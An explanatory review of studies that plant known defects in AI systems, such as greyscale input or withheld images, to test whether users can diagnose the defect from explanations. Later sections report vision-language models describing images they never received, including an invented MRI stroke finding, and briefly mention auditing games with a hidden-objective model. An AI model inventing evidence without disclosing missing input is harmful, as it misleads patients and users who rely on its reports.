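# Can users diagnose a model's capability gap from its explanations? Evidence from studies that hide a known defect

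## Planting a defect to test whether people find it

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that develops ways to show people why an AI system gave the output it did. The hope behind much of this research is that a doctor or an engineer who can see the reasons for an output will be better able to notice that the system has gone wrong, and to say how. Researchers have seldom tested that hope on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, ran any kind of human study.

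Anyone who runs such a test needs a way to mark the users' answers. Suppose a user watches a system answer questions about photographs for half an hour and reports that it cannot count. With an ordinary system, nobody knows whether the user has found a real weakness or just seen three unlucky answers. A modern system draws on many abilities to do a single task, and even its developers have trouble isolating those abilities and establishing their limits, as Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Illusion of Competence*.

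A planted defect is a fault that researchers put into a system on purpose, so that they know the correct diagnosis before the study begins. Sieker and colleagues, for instance, removed the colour from images before a question-answering system received them. The researchers don't tell participants about the defect, and count how many identify it.

A capability gap is something a system cannot do, such as see colour, rather than a single wrong answer. Detection means noticing that something is wrong with a system or an output. Diagnosis means naming what is wrong, for example "it cannot see colour". Diagnosis depends on the user's mental model, which is their picture of what the system can and cannot do.

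### What counts as an explanation

The word "explanation" covers very different things. A natural-language explanation is a sentence in which a system justifies its answer. For example, a system asked what season a photograph shows might output "winter, because there is snow on the roofs". A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, such as a page of algebra before the solution to a physics problem. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that users of the leading commercial models generally see a summary instead of the raw trace.

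A feature attribution is a heat map or a set of scores that is meant to show which parts of an input drove a prediction. In a heat map of a dog photo, the ears and muzzle might be red and the grass dark. A concept-based explanation uses properties that people have words for. For example, the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) can compute the share of zebra pictures for which nudging the network's internal state towards "stripes" would raise the score for "zebra". A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000.

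Any of these can convince people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation seems to people) from faithfulness (how well it reflects what produced the output). Developers often train the component that writes explanations on human-written ones, so it learns to produce the kind of reason a person would give, whether or not that reason had anything to do with the output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying reasons sensible, and assumes they produced the prediction.

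Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs and do better at their task, although the highlighting has no connection to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, and would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

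A planted defect gives researchers one certain fact about what produced the output, and they can check an explanation against it. If a system never received any colour information, an explanation that appeals to colour is unfaithful, at least on that point. But the imaginary heat map is a reason for caution in these studies, because participants could find a fault with the help of entirely unfaithful explanations.

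Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, looked at how people get from single explanations to a general view of a model. In one film-review sentence, an attribution method gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 towards a positive verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that words more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48 in 3.1% of cases, so a reader who concluded from this example that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words would usually be wrong. People who diagnose a model from its explanations generalise in the same way, usually from a handful of cases, and so could miss a fault.

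### Four ways to plant a fault

The simplest way to plant a defect is to remove part of the input. This leaves the model unchanged, and the researchers know exactly what it lacks. The drawback is that the defect is in the input rather than in anything the model has learned.

Researchers can make a model learn a defect by adding a spurious signal to its training data. This is an input feature that predicts the label in that data but has no real connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of prepubertal children in a data set for estimating bone age. A network can then get those cases right by detecting the tag.

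A model trained on data with a planted signal may not learn to rely on it. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained networks on the result. Even when every caption matched its picture, a test on pictures without captions showed that the network relied mainly on the picture to classify cabs. Researchers therefore have to check that the model uses the planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues add the signal to images that lack it and measure how often the prediction switches to the class associated with it. They count a model as defective if this rate is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10% for every signal they tried.

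In the caption experiment, fifty people also looked at heat maps from the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A planted signal should also be hard to spot in the data itself, or participants can find it without the explanations. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier data set built by inserting the word "text" at random places in positive film-review sentences and "video" in negative ones. The insertions make the sentences ungrammatical, and a reader soon sees the pattern. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative sentence containing the word "movie". The remaining sentences read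 naturally, but the trained model's accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, no better than chance.

Researchers can also leave the model alone and edit an error into its output. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted one mistake in each of 120 clean solutions. Half of the mistakes changed one digit, and the rest misstated a rule or formula without changing a digit. Language models then judged the solutions, and a catch counted only if the judge flagged the altered step and passed the original version of that step. The four judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. A mistake in one solution is not a capability gap, but edits can amount to one if they follow a rule. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) altered the predictions of models for stroke patients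 so that some copies understated the risk for every patient in a chosen subgroup.

The remaining way to plant a defect is to train it into the model. Liu and Yang mention auditing games, in which teams examine a language model that has a hidden objective. Researchers know the defect a little less exactly here than with a missing input, because they know what they trained for but must still establish that the model learned that and nothing broader.

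*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the input at test time. Its example of a parameter fault is a bug that resets some of the model's weights. Idahl and colleagues object that such a model gives wrong predictions, which routine performance checks would reveal. They think explanations are needed for models that are right for the wrong reasons.

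### Four things a study can measure

A participant examining the model that learned to treat "movie" as praise might notice that something is wrong (detection) or identify the word "movie" as the cause (diagnosis). She might also reject the model for deployment without being able to say why, or she might repair it. Idahl and colleagues describe four set-ups from earlier work, and a participant could do well in one and badly in another.

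In "identify and trust", participants see a faulty model's predictions with explanations, while a control group sees only the predictions. They have to identify the wrong reasons behind the model's decisions and say whether they would trust it in the real world, so this tests both diagnosis and willingness to rely on the model. In "model comparison", participants see explanations from two models that perform about equally well in validation, one of which has a bug, and choose the one they prefer. They don't have to identify the bug, and a random guess is right half the time.

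"Identify and improve" measures repair. Participants suggest, for example, which words the model should ignore, and the researchers retrain it and measure the change in test performance. A participant who removes "movie" just because it seems a dull word gets full credit. In "data contamination", the researchers flip, say, 10% of the training labels, then measure how many of the flipped examples participants find and how much correcting them improves the model. Participants detect errors one example at a time and don't need to work out what the model as a whole gets wrong.

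Willingness to deploy is the easiest of these to ask about and the hardest to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. Participants could give a low rating because they spotted the fault, saw wrong predictions or disliked the look of the heat maps, so the researchers also asked for a reason.

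Asking for reasons also separates detecting a defect from diagnosing it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke exactly one of a user's criteria. When the models rejected a bad recommendation, they named the broken criterion 98.1% of the time. But they could always see the customer review that revealed the violation, which made diagnosis about as easy as it can be.

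Idahl and colleagues object that most evaluations show participants only affected cases, which spares them the search that real debugging involves and may make explanations look more useful than they are. In the "movie" data set, for example, fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contain the word "movie", so a person who inspects 20 at random has at best an even chance of seeing one that does.

### Why a study needs two comparisons

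Suppose researchers blur all writing in street photographs before a system describes them. They show the system's answers and explanations to 100 people, and 70 report that it cannot read. Some may have inferred this from wrong answers alone, such as the system calling a bakery a bank when participants can plainly see the sign. To measure what the explanations add, the researchers need a no-explanation group, who see the system's outputs without explanations. If 40 out of 100 people in this group also report that the system cannot read, the explanations appear to account for 30 of the 70 correct diagnoses.

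They may still be worth nothing. Suppose the researchers repeat the study without the blurring, so the system reads well and makes only ordinary mistakes. Anyone who then reports that it cannot read has raised a false alarm.

| Reports, per 100 people, that the system cannot read | Blurred photographs | Sound system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with explanations | 70 | 65 |
| Answers only | 40 | 35 |

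The explanations added 30 complaints whether or not the system was defective. They made people more suspicious, but people remained just as poor at telling a broken system from a working one.

Researchers can measure this with signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends for studying human oversight of AI. The theory separates sensitivity, how well people detect errors, from response bias, their tendency to report them. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faulty cases that people report, F is the share of sound cases they report, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. In the invented study, d′ is 0.14 with explanations and 0.13 without.

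Some studies have not made these comparisons. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) discusses an earlier experiment in which 11 users explored a model with explanation tools and 4 mentioned a bug involving missing values. No one examined the model without the tools, so the result doesn't show whether the tools helped.

A no-explanation group can also show that an explanation isn't responsible for people's mistakes. Palod and colleagues showed people answers to hard entrance-exam problems, half of them wrong. Participants who saw a reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, and those who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%. Acceptance of correct answers was 75.0% with a trace and 60.4% without. With 25 people in each group, these figures are rough, but they fit poorly with the paper's summary that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

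The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why a test needs sound cases as well as defective ones. They varied how detailed an account of its own checking the recommender gave with each recommendation. The language models acting as overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations in every condition, so a test with only bad recommendations would have made them look almost perfect. But where the reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described, the overseers also rejected 39% of the good recommendations when there was no account and 60% when there was a detailed one. For one model, the rate rose from 58% to 96%.

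Liu and Yang had the same problem with a much stronger auditor. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 flawed and 8 clean stroke models, three times each, and let it query them for predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and its lists there were longer, averaging 17.3 problems against 10.0 for the flawed models. Still, it ranked the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so its reports were not indiscriminate. Many of the other problems it reported were real features of the models, typically a small jump in predicted risk at some age or blood pressure that the model had learned from the patient data. A "sound" model in these studies lacks the planted defect but can have other faults, so a participant who reports a fault in one may be right.

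## A visual question-answering system that lost colour

In November 2024, at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Sieker and colleagues presented their experiment on visual question-answering systems that had lost colour. Such systems receive an image and a question about it and return an answer. The ones in this experiment also explained each answer in natural language. Most people find such questions easy, and answering them takes several abilities that are fairly simple to tell apart. Sieker and colleagues asked participants about four: recognising colours, recognising shapes, recognising materials, and understanding the general scene, including the positions and relative sizes of objects.

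The researchers expected explanations to help people find the fault, because an explanation might show which ability failed when a wrong answer alone doesn't. If a system cannot see colour, its explanations should avoid colour words or use the wrong ones, and a participant looking at the original picture could notice.

### Photographs and computer-generated scenes

Half of the questions came from VQA-X, a collection of about 33,000 questions about everyday photographs, with human-written explanations. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, created it to train and test systems that justify their answers. For example, when asked whether a meal is healthy, their system answers "no" and mentions the hot dog. They avoided questions such as "What is the color of the banana?", because people have trouble explaining how they know a colour, and looked for questions that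 children under nine could not answer. Colour can still matter indirectly in VQA-X, since someone who wants to know what season a photograph shows will probably look at the colour of the leaves.

The other half came from the data set that Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CLEVR-X*. Each of its computer-generated scenes contains three to ten boxes, spheres and cylinders, which come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A typical question is how many cyan objects are to the right of the purple metallic ball. Salewski and colleagues used a complete record of the objects in each scene to generate the explanations automatically. Their software works through the question step by step (find the purple metallic ball, find everything to its right, keep the cyan objects, count them), records which objects it used, and puts them into a sentence template. This gave 3.6 million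 explanations, all correct by construction. The templates describe objects in the words of the question, so if the question mentions a purple metallic ball, the explanation does too.

### How the experiment worked

NLX-GPT, the main system in the study, joins the image encoder CLIP to a cut-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It writes the answer and the explanation in a single sentence, joined by "because". Uni-NLX has the same design, but its developers trained it on several collections of explanations. PJ-X, built by Park and colleagues, chooses an answer and then writes an explanation for it. Sieker and colleagues ran NLX-GPT on both kinds of question, Uni-NLX only on the generated scenes, and PJ-X only on the photographs.

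All three systems had learned from colour images. In the experiment, they received either the original image or a greyscale copy, as if a camera's colour sensor had broken after training. Participants always saw the image in colour.

To be sure that the missing colour caused the mistakes, the researchers kept a question only if the system answered it correctly from the colour image and incorrectly from the greyscale one. The final set had 128 items, each with an image, a question and a system's response. For each of the four combinations of system and data set, 16 items showed a response to the colour image and 16 to the greyscale one.

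The researchers recruited 160 native English speakers with normal colour vision through the online platform Prolific. Eighty saw only the system's answers, and the other eighty also saw explanations. Each person judged 32 items, giving 5,120 judgments in all, and each item was judged by 20 people per group. For every item, participants said whether the answer was correct. They then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the AI correctly recognised colours, shapes and materials, understood the scene, and was competent overall. The group with explanations also rated how well each explanation fitted the answer and the image, and how fluent it was.

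### What participants noticed

Participants were good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They called the greyscale answers wrong 88% of the time without explanations and 90% with them, and they accepted the colour answers at similarly high rates.

Participants also noticed that the explanations were bad. Their average ratings of how well an explanation fitted the image ranged from 1.5 to 2.0 across the systems for greyscale items, against 3.6 to 4.6 for colour items. They still found the greyscale explanations fairly fluent, with a median rating of 4. Both groups therefore had little trouble detecting that something was wrong. Whether they could diagnose the cause remained open, and Sieker and colleagues had made five predictions about this.

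| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Without explanations, all ratings are lower for greyscale items than for colour items | Confirmed |
| With explanations, mainly the colour and competence ratings are lower for greyscale items | Not confirmed: all ratings were lower |
| Without explanations, the four abilities get similar ratings on greyscale items | Not confirmed: colour got lower ratings than the rest |
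| With explanations, colour gets lower ratings than the other abilities on greyscale items | Weak support |
| On greyscale items, explanations raise the competence rating but not the colour rating | Half right: both rose |

*The Illusion of Competence* takes its title from the result in the last row. Averaged over the four combinations of system and data set, the colour rating for greyscale items was 1.74 without explanations and 2.20 with them. The ratings for shape, material, scene and overall competence also rose for every system, although the answers were the same with and without explanations and almost everyone could see that they were wrong.

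Some of that rise may be justified. If an explanation mentions a metal cube and the picture contains one, the participant has evidence that the system can recognise shapes and materials. Sieker and colleagues had predicted higher competence ratings for roughly this reason. Higher ratings for colour would not be justified, because nothing a greyscale system wrote could be evidence that it can recognise colour.

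### Whether colour stood out

A participant can overrate the system's colour vision and still see that colour is its weakest point. The gap between the colour rating and the other ratings therefore measures diagnosis better than the colour rating alone. Sieker and colleagues did not calculate this gap, but it can be calculated from their published means.

For NLX-GPT on the generated scenes, greyscale items shown without explanations got average ratings of 2.08 for shape, 1.94 for material and 1.97 for scene. The mean of these is 2.00, and the colour rating was 1.69, which is 0.31 points lower. With explanations, the three ratings were 2.95, 2.62 and 2.61, with a mean of 2.73, and the colour rating was 1.93, which is 0.80 points lower.

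| Greyscale items (answers only → with explanations) | Colour rating | Mean of shape, material and scene | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes, NLX-GPT | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.00 → 2.73 | 0.31 → 0.80 |
| Generated scenes, Uni-NLX | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.19 → 2.77 | 0.35 → 0.50 |
| Photographs, NLX-GPT | 1.73 → 2.36 | 1.94 → 2.44 | 0.21 → 0.08 |
| Photographs, PJ-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 1.88 → 2.36 | 0.17 → 0.11 |

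Explanations made colour stand out more as the weak point on the generated scenes, even though they also raised the colour rating. They made colour stand out less on the photographs. The paper's overall conclusion, that explanations don't help people find the limitation, averages over these two opposite results.

The same calculation for the colour items gives differences between −0.16 and 0.05, so participants weren't simply in the habit of marking colour down. A more serious worry is that, without explanations, many participants gave everything a 1, the lowest rating, so the ratings could not differ by much. Explanations raised the ratings, which allowed a larger difference. That could account for some of the widening on the generated scenes, but the ratings for the photographs also rose, and there the difference shrank.

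A better explanation is how often the questions mentioned colour. They did so for 59 of the 64 items with generated scenes, but only 3 of the 64 with photographs. Sieker and colleagues suggest that this contrast may explain the differences they saw between the data sets, which is plausible given how the systems produce colour words.

### Colour words without colour vision

The systems given greyscale images still used colour words, often correctly. In one example, the question was what season a photograph of grass and trees showed. NLX-GPT answered "summer" for the colour version, explaining that the grass was green and the trees cast shadows, and "fall" for the greyscale version, explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry. Trees are usually green, so a model trained on many descriptions of trees can produce the word without colour information from the image.

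A participant who looks at this photograph sees that the trees are indeed green. She can reasonably conclude that the system detects green and look for the mistake elsewhere, perhaps in its information about seasons. The explanation misleads her because it is plausible but unfaithful on this point.

In the generated scenes, a colour word in an explanation can come straight from the question. One question was whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The correct answer was "no", and the explanation from the colour image was that there were no large yellow shiny things. Given the greyscale image, NLX-GPT answered "yes" and described a large yellow shiny cylinder. It had learned from templates that repeat the question's wording, so it was likely to use "yellow" whatever the picture showed.

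In this case a participant can catch the error, because the explanation gives a colour to a particular object and the picture shows that no such object exists. That would explain why colour stood out more on the generated scenes. But the same explanation also listed two metal spheres and a metal cube, so it cited one yellow object and three metal ones as the reason for saying that there were more yellow ones. A participant could reasonably conclude instead that the system cannot count.

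Later research found that vision encoders carry some information about an object's typical colour even when the image is grey. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, turned pictures of 708 kinds of object grey and fed them to five image encoders, including a version of CLIP. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each object's typical colour from the encoder's internal activity. On kinds of object that were not in its training data, the probe was right 40 to 44% of the time, depending on the encoder. Always choosing the most common colour would have been right 14% of the time.

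Some of this might have come from brightness, since yellow things tend to look lighter than blue ones even in grey. Chen and colleagues evened out the brightness, and also tested grey versions of pictures in which objects had an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry. The probe could not recover the unusual colour but could still recover the typical one. It is apparently detecting the kind of object, and with it the colour such objects usually have. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the system may not use it.

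They also asked three complete vision-language models for the colour of the object in a greyscale image. The models gave the expected answer, "gray", between 15% and 23% of the time. Some of the other answers may have been "white" or "black", which a person might also give for a greyscale picture, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how often the models substituted the object's typical colour.

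The usual automatic test would have missed the planted defect. Developers of these systems often score an explanation by its similarity to one that a person wrote. Sieker and colleagues calculated one such score, BERTScore, and found almost no difference between the two conditions. NLX-GPT scored 0.76 with colour and 0.74 with greyscale on the generated scenes, and 0.72 with both on the photographs. Participants had rated the explanations from the two conditions near opposite ends of the scale for fit with the image.

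### What explanations did to the sound systems

According to the abstract, explanations generally raise people's view of a system's competence "regardless of its actual performance". This holds for the greyscale items. But for the colour items, where every answer was right, the published average competence rating was lower with explanations (4.29) than without them (4.48).

PJ-X accounts for most of the drop. Its competence rating fell from 4.50 to 3.71 and its colour rating from 4.38 to 3.80. Participants thought its explanations fitted the images less well than those of the other systems, and they seem to have rated it lower for this even though it had answered correctly. NLX-GPT's competence rating on photographs also fell, from 4.66 to 4.38, while the ratings of both systems on the generated scenes rose slightly. In an appendix, Sieker and colleagues cite the significant difference in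 competence ratings on colour items as further support for their conclusion, but their own means show that the difference is in the opposite direction overall.

Explanations therefore made the broken systems look better and the working ones, on average, slightly worse. Subtracting each system's greyscale average from its colour average shows the effect on the colour rating. A larger result means that participants distinguished the two more clearly.

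| Colour rating: colour items minus greyscale items | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes, NLX-GPT | 2.86 | 2.72 |
| Generated scenes, Uni-NLX | 2.49 | 2.47 |
| Photographs, NLX-GPT | 2.82 | 2.18 |
| Photographs, PJ-X | 2.67 | 1.55 |

The separation hardly changed on the generated scenes but shrank a good deal on the photographs. At least on the photographs, then, people became worse at telling a system that could see colour from one that could not, as well as more generous overall. This supports the paper's pessimism about explanations in a different way from its headline result.

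### How far the design supports the conclusion

Even that comparison is flawed because of how the researchers chose the items. Every colour item had a right answer and every greyscale item had a wrong one, so someone could have separated the two conditions very well without thinking about colour, just by giving high ratings after right answers and low ratings after wrong ones. The study has no wrong answers from a system that could see colour, which would be needed to check whether people blame colour specifically when it is at fault or give colour low ratings after any mistake.

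The selection also removed every case in which a greyscale system answered correctly. Those cases matter in practice because a user who sees a correct answer with the explanation "because the grass is green" has no reason to suspect that the system can't see colour. If the system is good at supplying likely colours, the defect could go unnoticed for a long time.

The systems may have lost more than colour. They had learned from colour images, so greyscale images were unfamiliar input. In the greyscale experiments by Chen and colleagues, the encoders also became worse at supporting object recognition. If the same happened here, participants who lowered their ratings for shapes and materials were partly right, and "it cannot see colour" was an incomplete diagnosis.

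The questionnaire made the task easier than real diagnosis in one respect. Every page asked about colour by name, so participants didn't have to think of it as a possible problem themselves. It is unknown how many would have done so unprompted.

The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Sieker and colleagues compared the ratings with Mann-Whitney tests, which treat every rating as independent. But each person rated 32 items, and someone who rates one item generously tends to rate the others generously too. They report a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the rise in the colour rating, which would be appropriate if some 2,500 different people had each given one rating.

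Even so, the rise is probably real. It averaged 0.46 points, and both groups saw the same items. With 80 people in each group, chance could easily produce a rise that large only if participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is hard to reach on a five-point scale when at least half of the ratings are 1 or 2. The changes in how much colour stood out are less certain, because three of the four are 0.15 points or smaller and each is based on 16 greyscale items.

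The largest problem is that participants never got to know any one system, because each person saw a mixture of items from all the systems, both data sets and both colour conditions. The researchers mixed the items on purpose because they worried that people who saw one setting for a long time would become "conditioned" to it, getting used to its style of answering and overreacting to any change.

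That is a reasonable precaution for collecting ratings of individual items, but it interferes with answering the paper's question. The instructions described one AI system, but participants were judging a mixture that could see colour about half the time. Nobody could have learned that the system was colour-blind, because the mixture wasn't, and a participant who remembered earlier items would have had good evidence against it. The experiment shows what people infer about an ability from one answer and one explanation, but it provides much less evidence about the mental model someone builds after a week with the same broken system.

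### Getting to know one system

An older study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), gave people more time with a single system and found that explanations could help. Participants watched a visual question-answering system handle 100 questions in 25 blocks of four. Each block had one question about an action, one about an attribute such as colour, one about an object and one that required counting. After each block, participants ranked the four question types by how well the system seemed to do on them.

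The researchers tested two systems, SVQA and the more accurate SOBERT, without planting a defect in either. They measured each system's accuracy on each kind of question and compared the participants' rankings with the true order. Both systems were best at action questions and worst at counting questions. SVQA, for instance, got 81% of the action questions right and 46% of the counting questions.

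Everyone saw the system's five likeliest answers with their probabilities, plus a measure of its overall confidence. The explanation groups also saw an attention map, a heat map of the image regions to which the system gave the most weight while working out its answer. By the last blocks, the correlation between the participants' ranking and the true one looked like this:

| System | Without attention maps | With attention maps |
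|---|---|---|
| SVQA | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| SOBERT | 0.611 | 0.921 |

Alipour and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for SVQA and a very small one for SOBERT, so the benefit is clear only for SOBERT. They think SOBERT's maps were more useful because the system also processes whole objects, which gives smoother maps that cover the relevant objects in the image. SVQA's maps were more scattered.

Each group had only ten people, so a few unusually good or bad judges could change these figures a lot. The SOBERT group without maps did worse than the corresponding SVQA group, which makes the improvement for SOBERT look larger. The explanation groups also had to rate how helpful each map was before they saw the answer, which may have made them pay closer attention to every question. Ranking four given categories is also easier than working out that a system lacks an ability.

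With those reservations, the result fits the objection to mixing. Participants who watched a stable system learned where it was weak, and their rankings improved over the session with and without maps. But the two studies also differ in the kind of explanation they showed. An attention map comes from the computation that produces the answer, whereas the sentences in the colour experiment came from models trained to imitate reference explanations. Nobody has yet separated the two factors by showing people one consistently colour-blind system with each kind of explanation.

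### Newer models and follow-up studies

The systems in the colour experiment were small and already old in 2024. Sieker and colleagues left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT because they wanted systems designed to produce explanations. They tried to include several other such systems, but the code was missing or wouldn't run. Larger models may no longer make up colours.

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) showed models line drawings of objects with strong colour associations and asked what colour each object was. In early 2026, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B still named the object's usual colour in 15 to 25% of cases when the drawing had no colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. No model invented a colour for plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour.

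These models could see the drawings perfectly well, so this is not a planted defect. It does show that the habit of supplying a likely colour survived in much more capable systems, though not in all of them. (Vision-language models can also answer questions about images that nobody gave them, which is a more extreme form of the same problem.)

Nemitz and colleagues also asked the models how much of an object must be coloured before they would call it that colour, then showed them drawings coloured in to different degrees. In one case GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50%, described the apple in the drawing as mostly white, and still answered "red". Its answers broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong colour association. Such contradictions might help users. In the apple example, the reasoning describes the picture correctly, so a user who read it could see that the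 answer contradicts it. The 2024 systems gave users no such clue, because their explanations described the invented colour as if it were in the image.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) cites the colour experiment as evidence that explanations can mislead. It tested people who could not check the image, as is the case for many blind users of such systems. Participants saw a question, an answer from the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5-7B and the model's explanation, then judged whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. On common-sense questions about photographs, participants accepted 61% of the wrong answers, and when they gave a verdict, they were right 59% of the time. In the colour experiment, where people could see the picture and did not have to rely mostly on the explanation, about 90% of the verdicts on wrong answers were correct.

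That part of the study had no group that saw answers alone, but a supplementary part used the same common-sense questions and showed participants the answer first and the explanation afterwards. When people had only the answer, between 63% and 86% of responses were "unsure". After the explanation, this fell to between 17% and 38%. Explanations made people more willing to decide but did not reliably improve their decisions. Across seven versions of the test, accuracy among those who gave a verdict rose in four and fell in three.

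He and colleagues then added a warning signal. One score measured how many of the visual details in an explanation a second model could confirm in the image, and another measured how well the explanation ruled out the alternative answers. When participants saw the product of the two scores, their accuracy rose from 59% to 70%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 61% to 45%. A random number in place of the score also cut that share, to 51%, but it made people reject more right answers and left their accuracy at 60%. So some of the drop in misplaced trust came from people becoming more suspicious when they saw any number. But participants who saw the real score also rejected fewer right answers, 9% instead of 14%.

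A check of this kind might have helped with the colour-blind systems on the generated scenes, where a second model with access to colour could detect that there was no yellow cylinder. It would have helped less with the photograph of the trees, because the second model would have confirmed that the trees were green. The check would then have counted the explanation as correct even though the system had no access to colour.

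## Vision-language models asked about images they were not given

The colour-blind systems received a greyscale picture, but in 2026 several groups withheld the picture entirely from much newer vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. The correct diagnosis is then simply that the model has no image, and users wouldn't have to diagnose anything if the reply mentioned this.

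Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found in *Mirage* (2026) that when vision-language models are asked about an image they were not given, most replies don't mention that it is missing. They call it mirage behaviour when a model describes the missing image without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that it is missing. They distinguish this from hallucination, where a model adds invented details to something it did receive.

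In one example, Gemini 3 Pro received a request to check an MRI scan for signs of a recent stroke, but no scan was attached. The model named the type of scan, described a large bright area in the left half of the brain, matched it to the region supplied by a particular artery, and concluded that the patient had had a stroke. It invented all of this evidence, which was specific and consistent with its conclusion.

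### How often models describe a missing image

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. Each question asks about an image, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, but the researchers sent it with no image and no other instructions. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They showed mirage behaviour more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

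GPT-5 checked only whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted every other reply as a mirage. The mirage rate therefore measures how often replies lacked such a warning, and a one-word answer counted as much as a detailed description.

People who use ordinary chat apps may see fewer mirages, because the models tested acknowledged missing images more often in those apps than through programming interfaces. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to a question largely removed the difference.

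Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed disease from medical images it had not been given. Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, in a prompt that said one image was attached. "Normal" was among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common in total, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a harmless mole failed to upload could get a detailed description of a cancer.

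*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions paired with the right image, a black image, or a wrong image from the same field or a different one. Its published mirage rate includes questions with the right image in the denominator, so it cannot exceed 75%. Among questions with a black or wrong image, the rate was 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4. These figures are probably too high, because the AI judge checked only for uncertainty and so would also count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage.

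When the prompt required the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, the shares fell to 15%, 16% and 24%. So these models can often detect an unsuitable image, but their ordinary replies don't mention the problem.

### Correct answers without the image

Wrong answers are the most obvious sign that a system is defective, but models without images often answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding. On average, the models scored 70 to 80% as high without the images as with them.

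That figure is somewhat inflated, because most of the tests are multiple-choice and guessing earns some points. MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical knowledge, has five options per question, so chance is 20%. The last column below shows the comparison after subtracting chance from both scores.

| MedXpertQA-MM | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
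| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and test, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 39.9 points from the images here. Even so, a large part of each score doesn't depend on the images.

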